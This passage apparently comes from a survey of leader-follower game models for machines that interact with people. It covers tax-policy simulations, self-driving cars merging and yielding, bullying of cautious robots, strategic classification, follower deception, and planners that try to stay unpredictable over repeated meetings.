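The 2020 experiments also tried a learned tax schedule on people. Groups of four Americans, recruited through the online job marketplace Mechanical Turk, played five-minute episodes for real money. The researchers removed trading because they could not find a usable interface for it. People also produced less than the simulated workers, so the researchers reduced the income thresholds to a third of their original values, without retraining the planner.

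In 51 episodes, the learned schedule did about as well as Saez's on equality multiplied by productivity, and significantly better than having no taxes. In another 60 episodes, it significantly outperformed Saez's schedule, US federal rates and no taxes on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to the poor. This is a respectable result for a schedule learned without human participants, although its 16% lead over Saez's in simulation did not clearly carry over to people.

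People also blocked one another's way to the wood and stone, and sometimes trapped each other in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of trading. But the screen showed participants how many more houses it would be profitable to build, which probably brought their behaviour closer to that of an optimising worker. The experiment compared tax schedules, so it can't show how much the planner lost by training on optimisers.

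Koster, Balaguer and colleagues measured that loss directly in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to pay into a common fund. One player always receives ten coins, and the other three each receive ten or fewer. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule determines how the players share it.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people contributed and voted, then trained a planner to find the sharing rule that would win as many votes as possible from these networks. They tried the rule on new people, added the data and repeated the process. Collecting more data matters because a new rule can provoke behaviour that the earlier recordings don't contain. In the final tests, people played under two rules and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

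| Rival to the learned rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Sharing by trained human referees | 63.3% |
| Rule trained on players who maximise their own return | 57.2% |

The last row shows the effect of the response model alone, because the two planners differed only in the simulated players they trained on. The rational model went wrong when people started with unequal amounts. The rule trained on it paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who made up the majority of voters, but the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When all four started with the same amount, the rational model was good enough that the two rules were about equally popular, with 47.9% voting for the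 one based on human play.

This result is unusually direct evidence that a leader can do better with a response model learned from people, although a 57% majority is modest and the game is much simpler than an economy. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) caution that simulated results are only as valid as the simulated agents and their fit to the data.

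*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tax problem but uses language models as the workers. There are up to 100 workers, each a small Llama model with a short biography, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. Incomes and demographic details follow US census statistics. Another copy of the model proposes the tax rates. In one version, a worker's payoff falls whenever its persona is dissatisfied with the taxes.

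The planner did well only if it gave the workers time to find their best response. It reached 62% of the best possible welfare with 8 steps between tax changes and 90% with 128 steps. Its final tax schedule raised welfare 93% above the level under US federal rates, and a search around that schedule found another that raised it by 114%.

These gains are in the welfare of simulated workers, measured by payoffs that the researchers assigned. They show that the planner can optimise against its own model of the followers. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one small language model, and that their personas only approximate how traits such as age and occupation combine in the population. A persona can also express a convincing attitude to tax without changing its working hours as a real person would. The same problem may affect the simulated users that developers use to test chat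 assistants.

### Probing for the objective

A machine that is unsure what someone wants can act to find out, as Sadigh and colleagues' car did when it edged into a lane to see whether the driver there was attentive. A gentler merge would likewise help the machine tell the careless driver from the careful one.

However, the machine may learn slowly. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for the two drivers and leaves the larger gap. If the driver brakes, the probability that he is the careless one falls only from 50% to 48%, and ten such replies in a row would lower it only to about a third. If he keeps speed, the probability jumps to 85%, but the larger gap is meant to avoid this reply.

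Chen and colleagues use Fisher information to choose the leader's probes. This measures how strongly the probabilities of the follower's replies depend on the unknown part of his objective. For a driver who keeps speed with probability p, the information about his preference for braking is

I = λ²p(1 − p)

A car learns the most about a driver from a merge that the driver is as likely to refuse as to accept (p = 0.5). It should therefore probe only with moves it can still abort.

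One of their algorithms balances learning against the leader's own costs by subtracting a bonus for information from the expected cost of each move. The bonus shrinks over time. In 300 simulated runs of 100 rounds each, a leader using this algorithm got close to the Stackelberg equilibrium sooner than one that simply acted on its current estimate. The advantage later disappeared because ordinary play had given both leaders enough data.

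The leader in this method knows λ and the general form of the follower's costs, and has to estimate only some numbers within that form. Fixing λ assumes away the ambiguity between an odd objective and a poor choice. If the real follower is more careless than λ implies, the leader may mistake his errors for preferences. Probing also can't find an explanation that the designers left out of the model. No weights on the available features would have been right for the drivers whose lane changes Siebinga and colleagues' model could not explain, and more observations might only have made a planner more confident in the wrong weights.

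### Watching how well the model fits

Another remedy is to rely on the model only while it predicts well. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) builds this into a safety monitor, a program that takes over from the planner when a collision is close to becoming unavoidable. A conventional monitor guards against anything the other driver could physically do, so it is very safe but interrupts many merges that would have gone well.

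The new monitor narrows the range of behaviour it guards against, in five steps:

1. It solves two leader-follower games, one with the person as follower and one with the person as leader. The logit formula then gives the probability of each path the person might take, for λ = 0.1, 1 and 20.
2. It compares these predictions with the person's recent driving and updates its belief about both the role and λ.
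3. It averages the predictions over that belief and discards paths with a probability of 0.001 or less.
4. It finds the most extreme acceleration, braking and steering in the remaining paths, and assumes that the person could do anything within those limits at the worst possible moment.
5. It determines the positions and speeds from which the car could then no longer be sure of avoiding a collision. If the car reaches the edge of this unsafe set, the monitor overrides the planner and steers away.

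If the person drives in a way that fits neither role, belief shifts to λ = 0.1, which makes all paths almost equally likely. The monitor then discards hardly any of them, and the unsafe set grows back towards its worst-case size.

Tian and colleagues compared the two monitors at a roundabout and on a highway, with 20 simulated encounters for each type of driver. The table gives the average number of time steps in which the monitor overrode the planner.

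| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case | Roundabout, adaptive | Highway, worst-case | Highway, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the modelled game | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Plays it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

No collisions occurred under either monitor. With the estimate of the role but not of λ, the car hit the driver who ignored it in 25% of the roundabout encounters. With a model in which people never react to the car, it had no collisions, but the monitor intervened about as often as the worst-case one, even when the driver was cooperative.

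They also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers, treating one car in each as the robot. The adaptive monitor flagged fewer encounters as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did. It still flagged some encounters that the drivers had handled on their own, so it was more cautious than they were.

This approach doesn't need to distinguish odd objectives from poor choices. Either can make the person's driving improbable under the model, which makes the monitor more cautious. However, the car may then freeze again in front of a driver it can't predict.

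The simulated distracted driver was fairly easy to detect because he held his controls constant throughout. A driver who behaves as the follower model predicts and then looks down at a phone would be harder to detect, since the monitor would still be using narrow limits when the driving changed. Tian and colleagues' tests do not show how quickly the monitor would recover with real people.

### When the wrong model costs less

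All these remedies assume that a more accurate model of the follower helps the leader. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) proves that it sometimes does not, even if the follower gives an exact best response.

In their example, two players try to keep a number x close to zero, and each dislikes making an effort. At every step, x changes to

1.7x + 1.4u + 0.5v

where u is the leader's push and v is the follower's. The number starts at 7.6. The leader announces five pushes, and the follower replies with his own five. After three steps, the leader makes a new plan for the remaining two, and the follower replies again. The table compares a leader who knows the follower's costs with one who wrongly believes that effort is cheaper for him than it is.

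| | Right model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's first push | −4.60 | −2.28 |
| Follower's first push | −7.53 | −13.43 |
| Leader's cost before the new plan | 1,443.2 | 1,227.7 |
| Leader's cost after it | 50.7 | 162.9 |
| Leader's total cost | 1,493.9 | 1,390.6 |

The leader with the wrong model expects more help, so it announces less effort. The follower believes the announcement and works harder to make up for it. This saves the leader more in the first three steps than it loses in the last two.

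This result depends on the new plan. With the right model, the leader's original plan ended with two small pushes in the wrong direction, 0.19 and 0.12. Announcing them gave the follower a reason to work harder from the start. By the fourth step he had already done that work, so the leader replaced the two pushes with −1.06 and −0.30. Game theorists call such a plan time-inconsistent because the leader later prefers to abandon it.

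The right model guarantees the lowest cost only if the leader carries out the whole announced plan. The pushes that Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues list imply that keeping to the original plans would have cost about 1,646 with the right model and 1,919 with the wrong one. A leader who changes plans combines the beginning of one plan with the end of another. Neither calculation optimises that combination, so a wrong model can produce a better beginning by luck.

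A wrong model can also lower the leader's cost in feedback play, where making a new plan changes nothing. In a second example, the leader's cost was 299.4 with a wrong model and 347.2 with the right one. The wrong model led the leader to do almost nothing, so the follower did more. A leader with the right model would gain by committing to a less active strategy, but it can't do so in feedback play. The mistaken belief has much the same effect as that commitment.

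The result is relevant to self-driving planners of the 2016 type because they make a new plan at every step, but it is a poor reason to use a bad model. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues also ran sets of 1,000 simulated encounters in which the leader had to avoid a follower that was tracking it, avoiding it or indifferent to it. Wrong models sometimes did better than the right one against followers that tracked or avoided the leader, but never against indifferent ones. On average, the right model stayed closest to the lowest cost, and the wrong ones had much higher costs. The occasional gain from a wrong model in the open-loop game also depends on the follower believing each new plan even though the leader has just dropped the last one.

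## People who exploit a predictable machine

A thief who studies the patrols and picks the weakest door opposes the defender, but he is still a follower, so a leader-follower planner can account for him. The model fails when a person acts in order to change what the machine does next. For example, a driver who holds his speed because he knows the self-driving car beside him will brake has become the leader.

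### A car that has to pull back

In the original merging game, a driver who kept speed after the machine cut in caused a crash. Suppose instead that the machine pulls back whenever the driver keeps speed. The machine gets 0 for the failed attempt because it has lost time and must start again. The driver gets 3, the same as if the machine had waited.

| | Human brakes | Human keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
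| Machine cuts in | 3, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Machine waits | 0, 2 | 1, 3 |

Keeping speed is now better for the driver whatever the machine does. A machine that predicts this gets 0 from trying and 1 from waiting, so it waits. The original game had three Nash equilibria, but this one has only the driver's favorite, and the machine gains nothing by moving first. The driver does not need to be hostile or especially clever to exploit this.

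To regain the lead, the machine would have to complete some merges even when the other driver doesn't brake. As before, a driver brakes only if he sees at least about a 15% chance that the car will not back off. If every driver knew about this threat and braked, there would be no crashes. But a driver looking at a phone would not respond to the threat, and some of those encounters would end in a crash.

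A safe car can still make progress among people who do not know its rule, or who let it in out of courtesy. If a share y of drivers brake, an attempt is worth 3y on average, which is better than waiting when y is above one third. The car's success depends on most drivers not exploiting its rule, which they could easily learn.

### Bullying on a one-lane bridge

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used an online game to test whether people would exploit this weakness. A person and a self-driving car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. One of them starts noticeably closer and has the right of way. The person earns 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds it takes to get across. Fifty-five Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk each played 20 rounds, 18 of them in a control group and 37 in an experimental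 group.

The control group met a car that was always cautious. When it had the right of way it drove onto the bridge, but it reversed off if the person came on too. Cooper and colleagues counted it as bullying if the person forced the car back and finished first, or blocked it until the round ended after 26 seconds. Sixteen of the 18 participants bullied the car, all of them more than once. One explained that "the other car was completely submissive". Only 32% of the group called their own driving fair, while 91% called the car's fair.

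With the experimental group, the car played tit-for-tat, basing its behaviour on the previous round. If the person had respected the right of way, it drove like the cautious car. If the person had bullied it, it drove to the bridge in the next round, blocked the way for 18 seconds and then crossed. It also sounded its horn while a person was bullying it and throughout each punishment round.

Cooper and colleagues calculated the punishment by adding a condition to the leader's usual problem:

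Choose m to maximise U(m, R(m)), subject to V(m, R(m)) ≤ θ.

The car does as well as it can while keeping the person's earnings at or below the cap θ, even if the person plays a best response. The researchers solved this for a simplified bridge with four positions for each car, and set θ at 2 cents. Without a cap, the formula gives the ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the car in this game always crosses first, whether or not it has the right of way. At the other extreme, a car designed only to minimize the person's earnings would block the bridge for ever.

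In the experimental group, 14 of the 31 people who bullied the car at least once never did it again, compared with none of the 16 in the control group (p = 0.0016). The share who called their own driving fair rose to 73%, and 85% still thought the car's driving was fair.

Unlike the threat of a crash, punishment can work because the car can carry it out safely. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the block and the horn, though participants' comments suggest that the lost money mattered most. Cooper and colleagues found that without honking, people did not understand why the car behaved as it did.

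The car on the bridge also meets the same person again at once, an advantage it would lack in traffic. The solutions for different values of θ imply that a person earns about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by crossing second. Bullying therefore gains about 2 cents, and the punishment costs at least 8. A driver who cares only about money would keep bullying if he expected to face that 8-cent loss less than one time in four. In a city, the next robotaxi he meets is unlikely to respond to what he did to the last one, unless the operator keeps records on other drivers. A car that blocks a real road for 18 seconds also delays its own passenger and everyone behind it.

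### Pedestrians and robotaxis

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) argues that pedestrians will give way less often to self-driving cars than to human drivers. He treats a crossing as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians have more to lose in a collision than drivers do. They now usually yield even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted, according to Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). They would know that a self-driving car is neither, and that it will obey the law.

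Suppose being hit is 10,000 times as bad as having to wait. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 10,000. A pedestrian can rarely be that sure of an unfamiliar human driver, but might be that sure of a machine with a good record. People's inattention makes it dangerous for a machine to lead, but it also helps human drivers to lead, because nobody can count on them to stop.

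Millard-Ball expects cyclists to gain the same advantage. He also expects self-driving cars to cut in front of one another, since each can rely on the other to brake. The argument applies only where cars have room to stop, because a fast-moving car will hit someone who steps out two metres ahead of it even if it brakes immediately.

Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three outcomes that Millard-Ball considers. Pedestrians may take over city centres, with cars dropping people off at the edge. Governments may respond with fences, fines and rules that make pedestrians liable for collisions. Or people may keep driving themselves, because a human driver can still make pedestrians wait.

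This was a thought experiment, and the evidence from real streets is still mostly anecdotal. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* describes a video in which a driver says she goes first at stop signs even when a Waymo has the right of way, because she knows it will stop. People had good reason to expect Waymos to yield. In *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), an interview published by the radio station KRWG, the reporter Katherine Bindley says that if a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other car go first.

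Waymo has since changed its software. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, says the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He says this is necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. At one four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting for its turn. Another surprised a pedestrian by starting to accelerate as soon as he had cleared the front of the car.

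Ludwick's reason for the change is the disruption that timid cars cause, so the change is not evidence that bullying had become common. It may still discourage bullying, since a driver can no longer count on a Waymo to wait. But the car must brake for someone who goes anyway, so the payoffs are the same as with a car that pulls back. Assertive driving mainly makes people less certain of those payoffs, and drivers who test the car a few times could regain that certainty.

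In November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers showed how a determined driver can stop such a car. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes them holding back freeway traffic while a crew cleared debris. A Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car fell back into line. The officers were doing their job rather than taking advantage of the car, and nothing connects the car's attempt to pass with the more assertive software.

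Yielding more often would not necessarily be safer. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo was at fault, it had almost always been too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Buying books to pass the test

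Schools, banks and email providers increasingly use classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into groups such as accepted and rejected. Anyone who knows how a classifier works can try to get the result they want. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because studies have found that this number predicts success. Parents who know the rule can improve their child's chances by filling an attic with books that nobody will read.

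Hardt and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game. The leader publishes a classifier. The follower sees it and can then change his features, the facts about him that the classifier uses, at a cost. He gets 1 if the classifier accepts him and −1 if it rejects him, so he changes his features to avoid rejection if the cost is below 2. The leader wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

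Suppose that the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and that each extra book costs a family 0.04. A family will then buy up to 49 books to get in, but not 50, which would cost 2, as much as admission is worth to it. If the school requires 101 books, every family with at least 52 can buy enough to qualify. If it requires 150, only families that started with at least 101 will reach the threshold, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted.

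Hardt and colleagues propose this shifted threshold as a defence. They proved that a program can efficiently find a nearly optimal threshold from examples if the cost of changing features is "separable". Roughly, this means that each set of features has a number, and the cost of moving from one set to another is the difference between their numbers. For more general costs, even getting close to the optimum is NP-hard.

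They tested the method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They roughly scored how much a spammer would lose by changing each of 15 features. Removing a link scored high because it defeats the purpose of the message, while adding words scored low. Their classifier outperformed a standard one even with little gaming and with errors in the assumed scores. However, they calculated the spammers' responses as best responses, so the test does not show how real spammers would have reacted.

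The defence burdens honest people. In the school example, a family with 101 books has to buy 49 more to prove something that was already true. Hardt and colleagues reject secrecy as a reliable alternative, because information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions.

A school is in a stronger position than a car that must pull back, since it can turn an applicant away without causing an accident. But *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that people can still become the leaders if an institution keeps adjusting its rule to what they have done, instead of fixing the rule and letting them adapt. Each side may prefer to lead or to follow, depending on the payoffs.

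### When some families do not buy books

The threshold of 150 is right only if every family calculates exactly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that researchers still commonly make this assumption. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that it is a poor basis for designing classifiers. Hardt had helped introduce the original model.

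Their first objection is that it predicts patterns that real data often lack. With perfect best responses, families that buy books stop at exactly 150, so there should be a spike at 150 and nobody just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for similar patterns around real thresholds:

- Lenders in the United States commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best rates. The scores in a 2003 dataset show no break there.
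- Yelp, a review site, rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to post fake reviews. Ratings show no significant jump at the points where the rounding changes.
- Scores in New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but because teachers were adjusting them during marking. The jump disappeared after reforms to the marking.

A field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues offers more direct evidence. Participants earned a reward if a phone app classified them as having a high income. Those who saw the app's exact formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Without the formula, participants often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction.

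The exact model also gives misleading results about retraining, in which an institution keeps updating its classifier to fit the latest data. If every family games the rule, the threshold of 150 is stable. Nobody has between 101 and 149 books, so the school sees no reason to lower it. But if a few families never buy books, and some of them have 120, the school can see that it is rejecting children it wants, so it lowers the threshold to 101. Families with 52 or more then buy enough books to qualify, the school raises the threshold again, and the cycle repeats. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, in a model with a single feature, no threshold is stable if some share of people, however small, does not respond to the rule.

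A third problem is that the exact model leads to especially demanding rules. If 30% of families never buy books, a threshold of 150 turns away 30% of the children from homes with 101 to 149 books, although all of them qualify. Jagadeesan and colleagues compared the exact model with a broad class of alternatives in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and a lower threshold never makes anyone worse off. Under mild conditions, the exact model produced the highest threshold and so placed the greatest burden on qualified people.

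A model called noisy response assumes that each person gives a best response to a slightly wrong version of the rule. A family that believes the threshold is 145 buys books up to 145 and is rejected. A margin of error in people's choices would not explain this, because someone who knows the rule has no reason to buy books and then stop just short of the threshold. With noisy response, the spike and the gap disappear, stable thresholds exist even if some people never respond, and the best threshold is lower. An institution can estimate the noise from information about individuals before it puts a rule into use.

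### Pretending to want something else

People can also exploit a machine while it is still learning what they want. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranger who can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher who chooses one to raid. Depending on black-market prices, the poacher values either area 1 much more or both areas equally. The ranger thinks the two cases are equally likely and tries to learn which one applies from how the poacher responds to different patrols.

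The ranger's best plan against a poacher who prefers area 1 is to patrol that area three quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an average payoff of 0. If the poacher values both areas equally, the best plan is to divide the patrols evenly. A poacher who prefers area 1 can therefore raise his payoff from 0 to 1 by acting for a while as if he had no preference, because the ranger then switches to even patrols.

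The ranger can defend against this by committing in advance to a menu of patrols, one for each kind of poacher, designed so that nobody gains by pretending. Here the ranger need only patrol area 1 very slightly more than half the time when the poacher appears to have no preference. A poacher who really has no preference then raids area 2. One who is pretending must do the same to keep up the act, but area 2 is worth little to him, so he does better by being honest.

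| | Payoff of a poacher who prefers area 1 | Ranger's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Poacher is honest | 0 | 0.25 |
| Poacher pretends, ranger does not expect it | 1 | 0 |
| Ranger uses the menu | 0 | 0.2475 |

One kind of poacher is indifferent between two replies, and the ranger does better overall by using the menu to steer him towards the one she likes slightly less.

Gan and colleagues proved that finding even a roughly optimal menu is NP-hard when there are many possible kinds of follower, although the problem is manageable when there are few. The leader can compute the best menu efficiently if she may also choose at random between several plans for each kind of follower and requires that honesty always be in the follower's interest.

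Deception by the follower can also help the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the follower gains by defecting whatever the leader does, so the leader defects too, and each gets −2. If the follower convincingly acts like someone who prefers to return cooperation, the leader can safely commit to cooperating, and each gets −1.

The trick that works on the ranger also works on a planner that tests drivers. In the earlier example, the machine starts with even odds that a driver is a leader or a follower, and one refusal to brake raises the probability that he is a leader to 90%. A driver who would give way if he had to can hold his speed at the first gentle nudge, while it is still safe, and the car will leave him alone. He risks little because a car designed to be considerate probes only with moves it can abort.

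### Learning more slowly on purpose

A menu requires the leader to know what kinds of follower she might face. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) study a leader who has to learn the follower's payoffs from scratch. A myopic follower gives the best response in each round, but a non-myopic one may accept a loss now to mislead the leader and gain later.

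A regular customer can gain by refusing to buy from a shop that learns what he will pay. If a product is worth 8 to him and is priced at 6, refusing to buy it gives up a gain of 2. If the shop responds by permanently cutting the price to 4, he gains an extra 2 in every later round. If he values each round at 90% of the one before, perhaps because he may stop using the shop, those later gains are worth 18 to him today, far more than the 2 he gave up.

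The defence is to wait before using what the follower's behaviour reveals. If the shop cuts its price only D rounds after the refusal, the extra gains are worth 2 × 0.9^D / (1 − 0.9). At D = 22, this falls just below 2, and refusing no longer pays. Haghtalab and colleagues prove the general version. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the follower discounts each round by a factor γ, a delay of D rounds ensures that he never gives up more than

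ε = γ^D / (1 − γ)

in any one round to mislead the leader. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 44 rounds brings ε below 0.1. The follower may still depart slightly from his best response, so the leader also needs a learning method that tolerates replies within ε of the best one. Haghtalab and colleagues designed such methods for security games, pricing and strategic classification. The leader can also collect replies in batches and update her plan only after each batch, which wastes less information than simply waiting.

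The delay slows learning, and more so when the follower is more patient. At γ = 0.99, getting ε below 0.1 takes a delay of nearly 700 rounds. The method also relies on the follower understanding how the leader learns, which is more realistic for a professional bidder in online auctions than for someone driving to work.

A driver has little reason to mislead a fleet of self-driving cars in this way. If the operator learns from thousands of people, one driver's behaviour barely changes the software, and most of any benefit goes to others. He gains much more by holding his speed because the car must brake. Delaying the software's learning doesn't prevent this, because he gets what he wants within a second or two.

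## People who learn over repeated meetings

A leader-follower planner uses the same model of a person's responses at the hundredth meeting as at the first. Most of the experiments so far could not test whether those responses change, because people met the machine only a few times or, as in Yang and colleagues' security games, learned their results only at the end. On the one-lane bridge, most people soon found that a cautious car would reverse for them. Even people who don't want to exploit a machine get better at predicting it, which may change how they respond.

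### Thirty-six drives with the same car

In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested how long a Stackelberg planner keeps its influence. Their simulated car treated every meeting as a separate leader-follower game. Its reward was the negative of the human driver's speed, with a penalty of 10 for a collision, so slowing the driver down increased its reward. It modelled the driver as maximising the on-screen score, which rose with distance travelled and fell sharply after a collision.

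Each participant met the automated car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. Ten people drove in a laboratory with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, where they watched the start of each meeting as an animation and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. The laboratory drivers first practised without the automated car until they reached expert scores, so that general improvement in their driving would not be mistaken for a change in how they responded to the car.

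The table compares the first meeting with the last. A negative statistic means people passed more often, or travelled farther, at the last meeting.

| Road | Online: passing instead of yielding | Laboratory: distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Z = −5.798, p < 0.001 | t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001 |
| Highway | Z = −4.583, p < 0.001 | t(9) = −2.4, p < 0.05 |
| Intersection | Z = −3.838, p < 0.001 | t(9) = −3.1, p < 0.05 |
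| Roundabout | Z = −1.155, p = 0.248 | t(9) = −5.6, p < 0.001 |

The exception is the online version of the roundabout. People there rarely yielded to the car even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the car had little influence to lose. In the laboratory, the car's influence fell at the roundabout too.

A driver who knew the car's plan from the start and gave the best reply to it would have had nothing to learn. The decline therefore suggests that other premises were false at the first meeting. Participants may have become better at predicting the car, better at choosing a reply, or more confident that it would avoid them. The study doesn't separate these explanations. It also had no comparison car with a different planner, so some of the change could have occurred because people get bolder after playing any game for a while.

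The car's objective probably made the decline steeper. People have a strong reason to find a way round a car designed to hold them up, but not round one that merges once and drives on. The online participants also never drove, and nobody in either group could lose more than points.

### Keeping people unsure

Sagheb and colleagues' remedy is to make the machine harder to predict. They tried three ways of doing this:

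- **Noise.** The car solves the usual problem, then adds small random changes to its steering and acceleration, within limits meant to prevent collisions.
- **State entropy.** The car gets a bonus for following a path unlike its earlier ones.
- **Belief entropy.** The car gets a bonus for leaving the person uncertain about what it is trying to achieve.

For the third, the planner assumes that the person keeps a belief b(θ) about the car's objective θ and updates it after each meeting:

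new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × exp(U(θ))

U(θ) is how well the car's latest behaviour served objective θ. The planner then maximises its ordinary reward plus a weight times the entropy of the new belief. In the driving example, the uncertainty is about whether the car's objective includes avoiding collisions.

In simulations, the researchers paired these planners with five kinds of artificial driver, two of which imitated the laboratory participants' early and late highway drives. The belief-entropy planner slowed all five significantly more than the ordinary or noisy planner did.

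A further experiment tested belief entropy on 11 people who walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while a drone crossed their path. The ordinary Stackelberg drone always backed off when a person came within a fixed distance. The belief-entropy drone switched at random between backing off at a shorter distance and at a longer one. Each person crossed paths with each drone 25 times. The belief-entropy drone spent significantly less time in reverse than the Stackelberg drone (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001).

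This statistic makes the result look firmer than it is, because it counts individual crossings although they came from only 11 people. It also measures the drone's own movement, so a drone that sometimes lets people come closer before it reverses may reverse less even if nobody changes how they walk. A third drone that always used the shorter distance would have shown how much of the benefit came from being unpredictable. The ordinary drone reversed for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (t(10) = −1.45, one-sided p = 0.09).

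### What it costs to be unpredictable

The merging game shows why a driver's uncertainty can preserve the machine's influence over him. As before, a driver who sees the machine cut in gains by keeping his speed only if he is more than 11/13 (about 85%) sure that it will pull back.

Over many meetings, a driver can learn how often the machine really pulls back. To keep its influence over drivers who have learned this, the machine must go ahead at least 2/13 of the time, or about 15%, when a driver refuses to brake.

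If one driver in 100 has not seen the car and all the others brake, about one merge in 650 will end in a crash. By the payoffs in the table, the machine still does much better by merging, averaging 2.95 instead of the 1 it gets from waiting, but no operator could run a car that crashed that often.

The worse a crash would be, the less often the machine has to go ahead for its threat to work. If the driver loses C points in a crash, the machine has to go ahead with probability 2/(C + 3), which is just under 2% for C = 100 and about one in 5,000 for C = 10,000. But the expected harm to a driver who hasn't looked, which is this probability times C, rises toward 2 points. It is 1.5 for C = 10, 1.9 for C = 100 and almost exactly 2 for C = 10,000. This is because the threat has to cancel the 2 points that an attentive driver gains by keeping speed instead of braking, and an inattentive driver bears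 that loss in full.

People may also fail to learn about a rare threat. Even if the car refuses to give way 15% of the time, a driver who tests it four times has about a 50% chance of seeing it give way every time. At 2%, he could test it 35 times with about the same chance. Many drivers would conclude that the car always gives way, and some of them would crash when it didn't.

The drone avoided this problem because it always backed off in the end and varied only the distance. The equivalent on the road is a late retreat that forces the other driver to brake hard. If the driver's payoff is then −4, instead of −10 for a crash, the car has to retreat late two times in seven to keep its influence. A late retreat does less harm than a crash, but it has to happen more often than a crash would.

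### A driver whose strategy changes

Instead of a fixed response model, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, give the person two hidden properties that change over time. The first, z, is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The second, φ, is the rule by which he changes strategy in response to the machine. With s for the physical situation, m for the machine's action and r for the person's, they evolve as

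z′ = g(s, m, r, z, φ)

φ′ = h(s, m, r, φ)

The machine can observe s but must infer z and φ. It keeps a belief about both, updates it after each of the person's actions, and chooses its own actions to maximize the total reward over all their meetings. This is a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a problem of planning over time when only part of the situation is visible. A driver might slow down the first few times a car merges in front of him, then start speeding up to close the gap. A planner that predicts this change can skip a merge that would have worked today.

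Earlier planners are special cases of this model. In the Stackelberg planner, z is the machine's own upcoming plan and there is no φ, so the person already knows the plan and never changes how he responds to plans. Another group of planners learns z from data but keeps φ constant, so a driver can switch between aggressive and defensive driving, but always by the same rule. These planners also assume that all uncertainty about the driver will disappear at the next step, which leaves no reason to probe. For the belief-entropy drone, φ is the person's estimate of the drone's objective, and the drone looks only one update ahead.

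Seeing the old assumptions side by side is useful, but a framework doesn't describe people better just because it can contain every earlier method. Designers still have to decide which rules φ a person might follow and how the person might switch between them. In one simulation, the artificial driver began as a follower, tried to lead after the car had merged in front of him in more than three of the last six meetings, and went back to following after a crash. The new planner slowed this driver more than the Stackelberg planner did and had fewer collisions. The test suited the new planner well because it could represent exactly this switch of roles.

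The study with people is more informative. Twenty participants drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. They met each of three automated cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for a total of 180 meetings per person. One car used the Stackelberg planner, another used the same planner with added noise, and the third used the new framework. All three had the same reward for slowing the participant.

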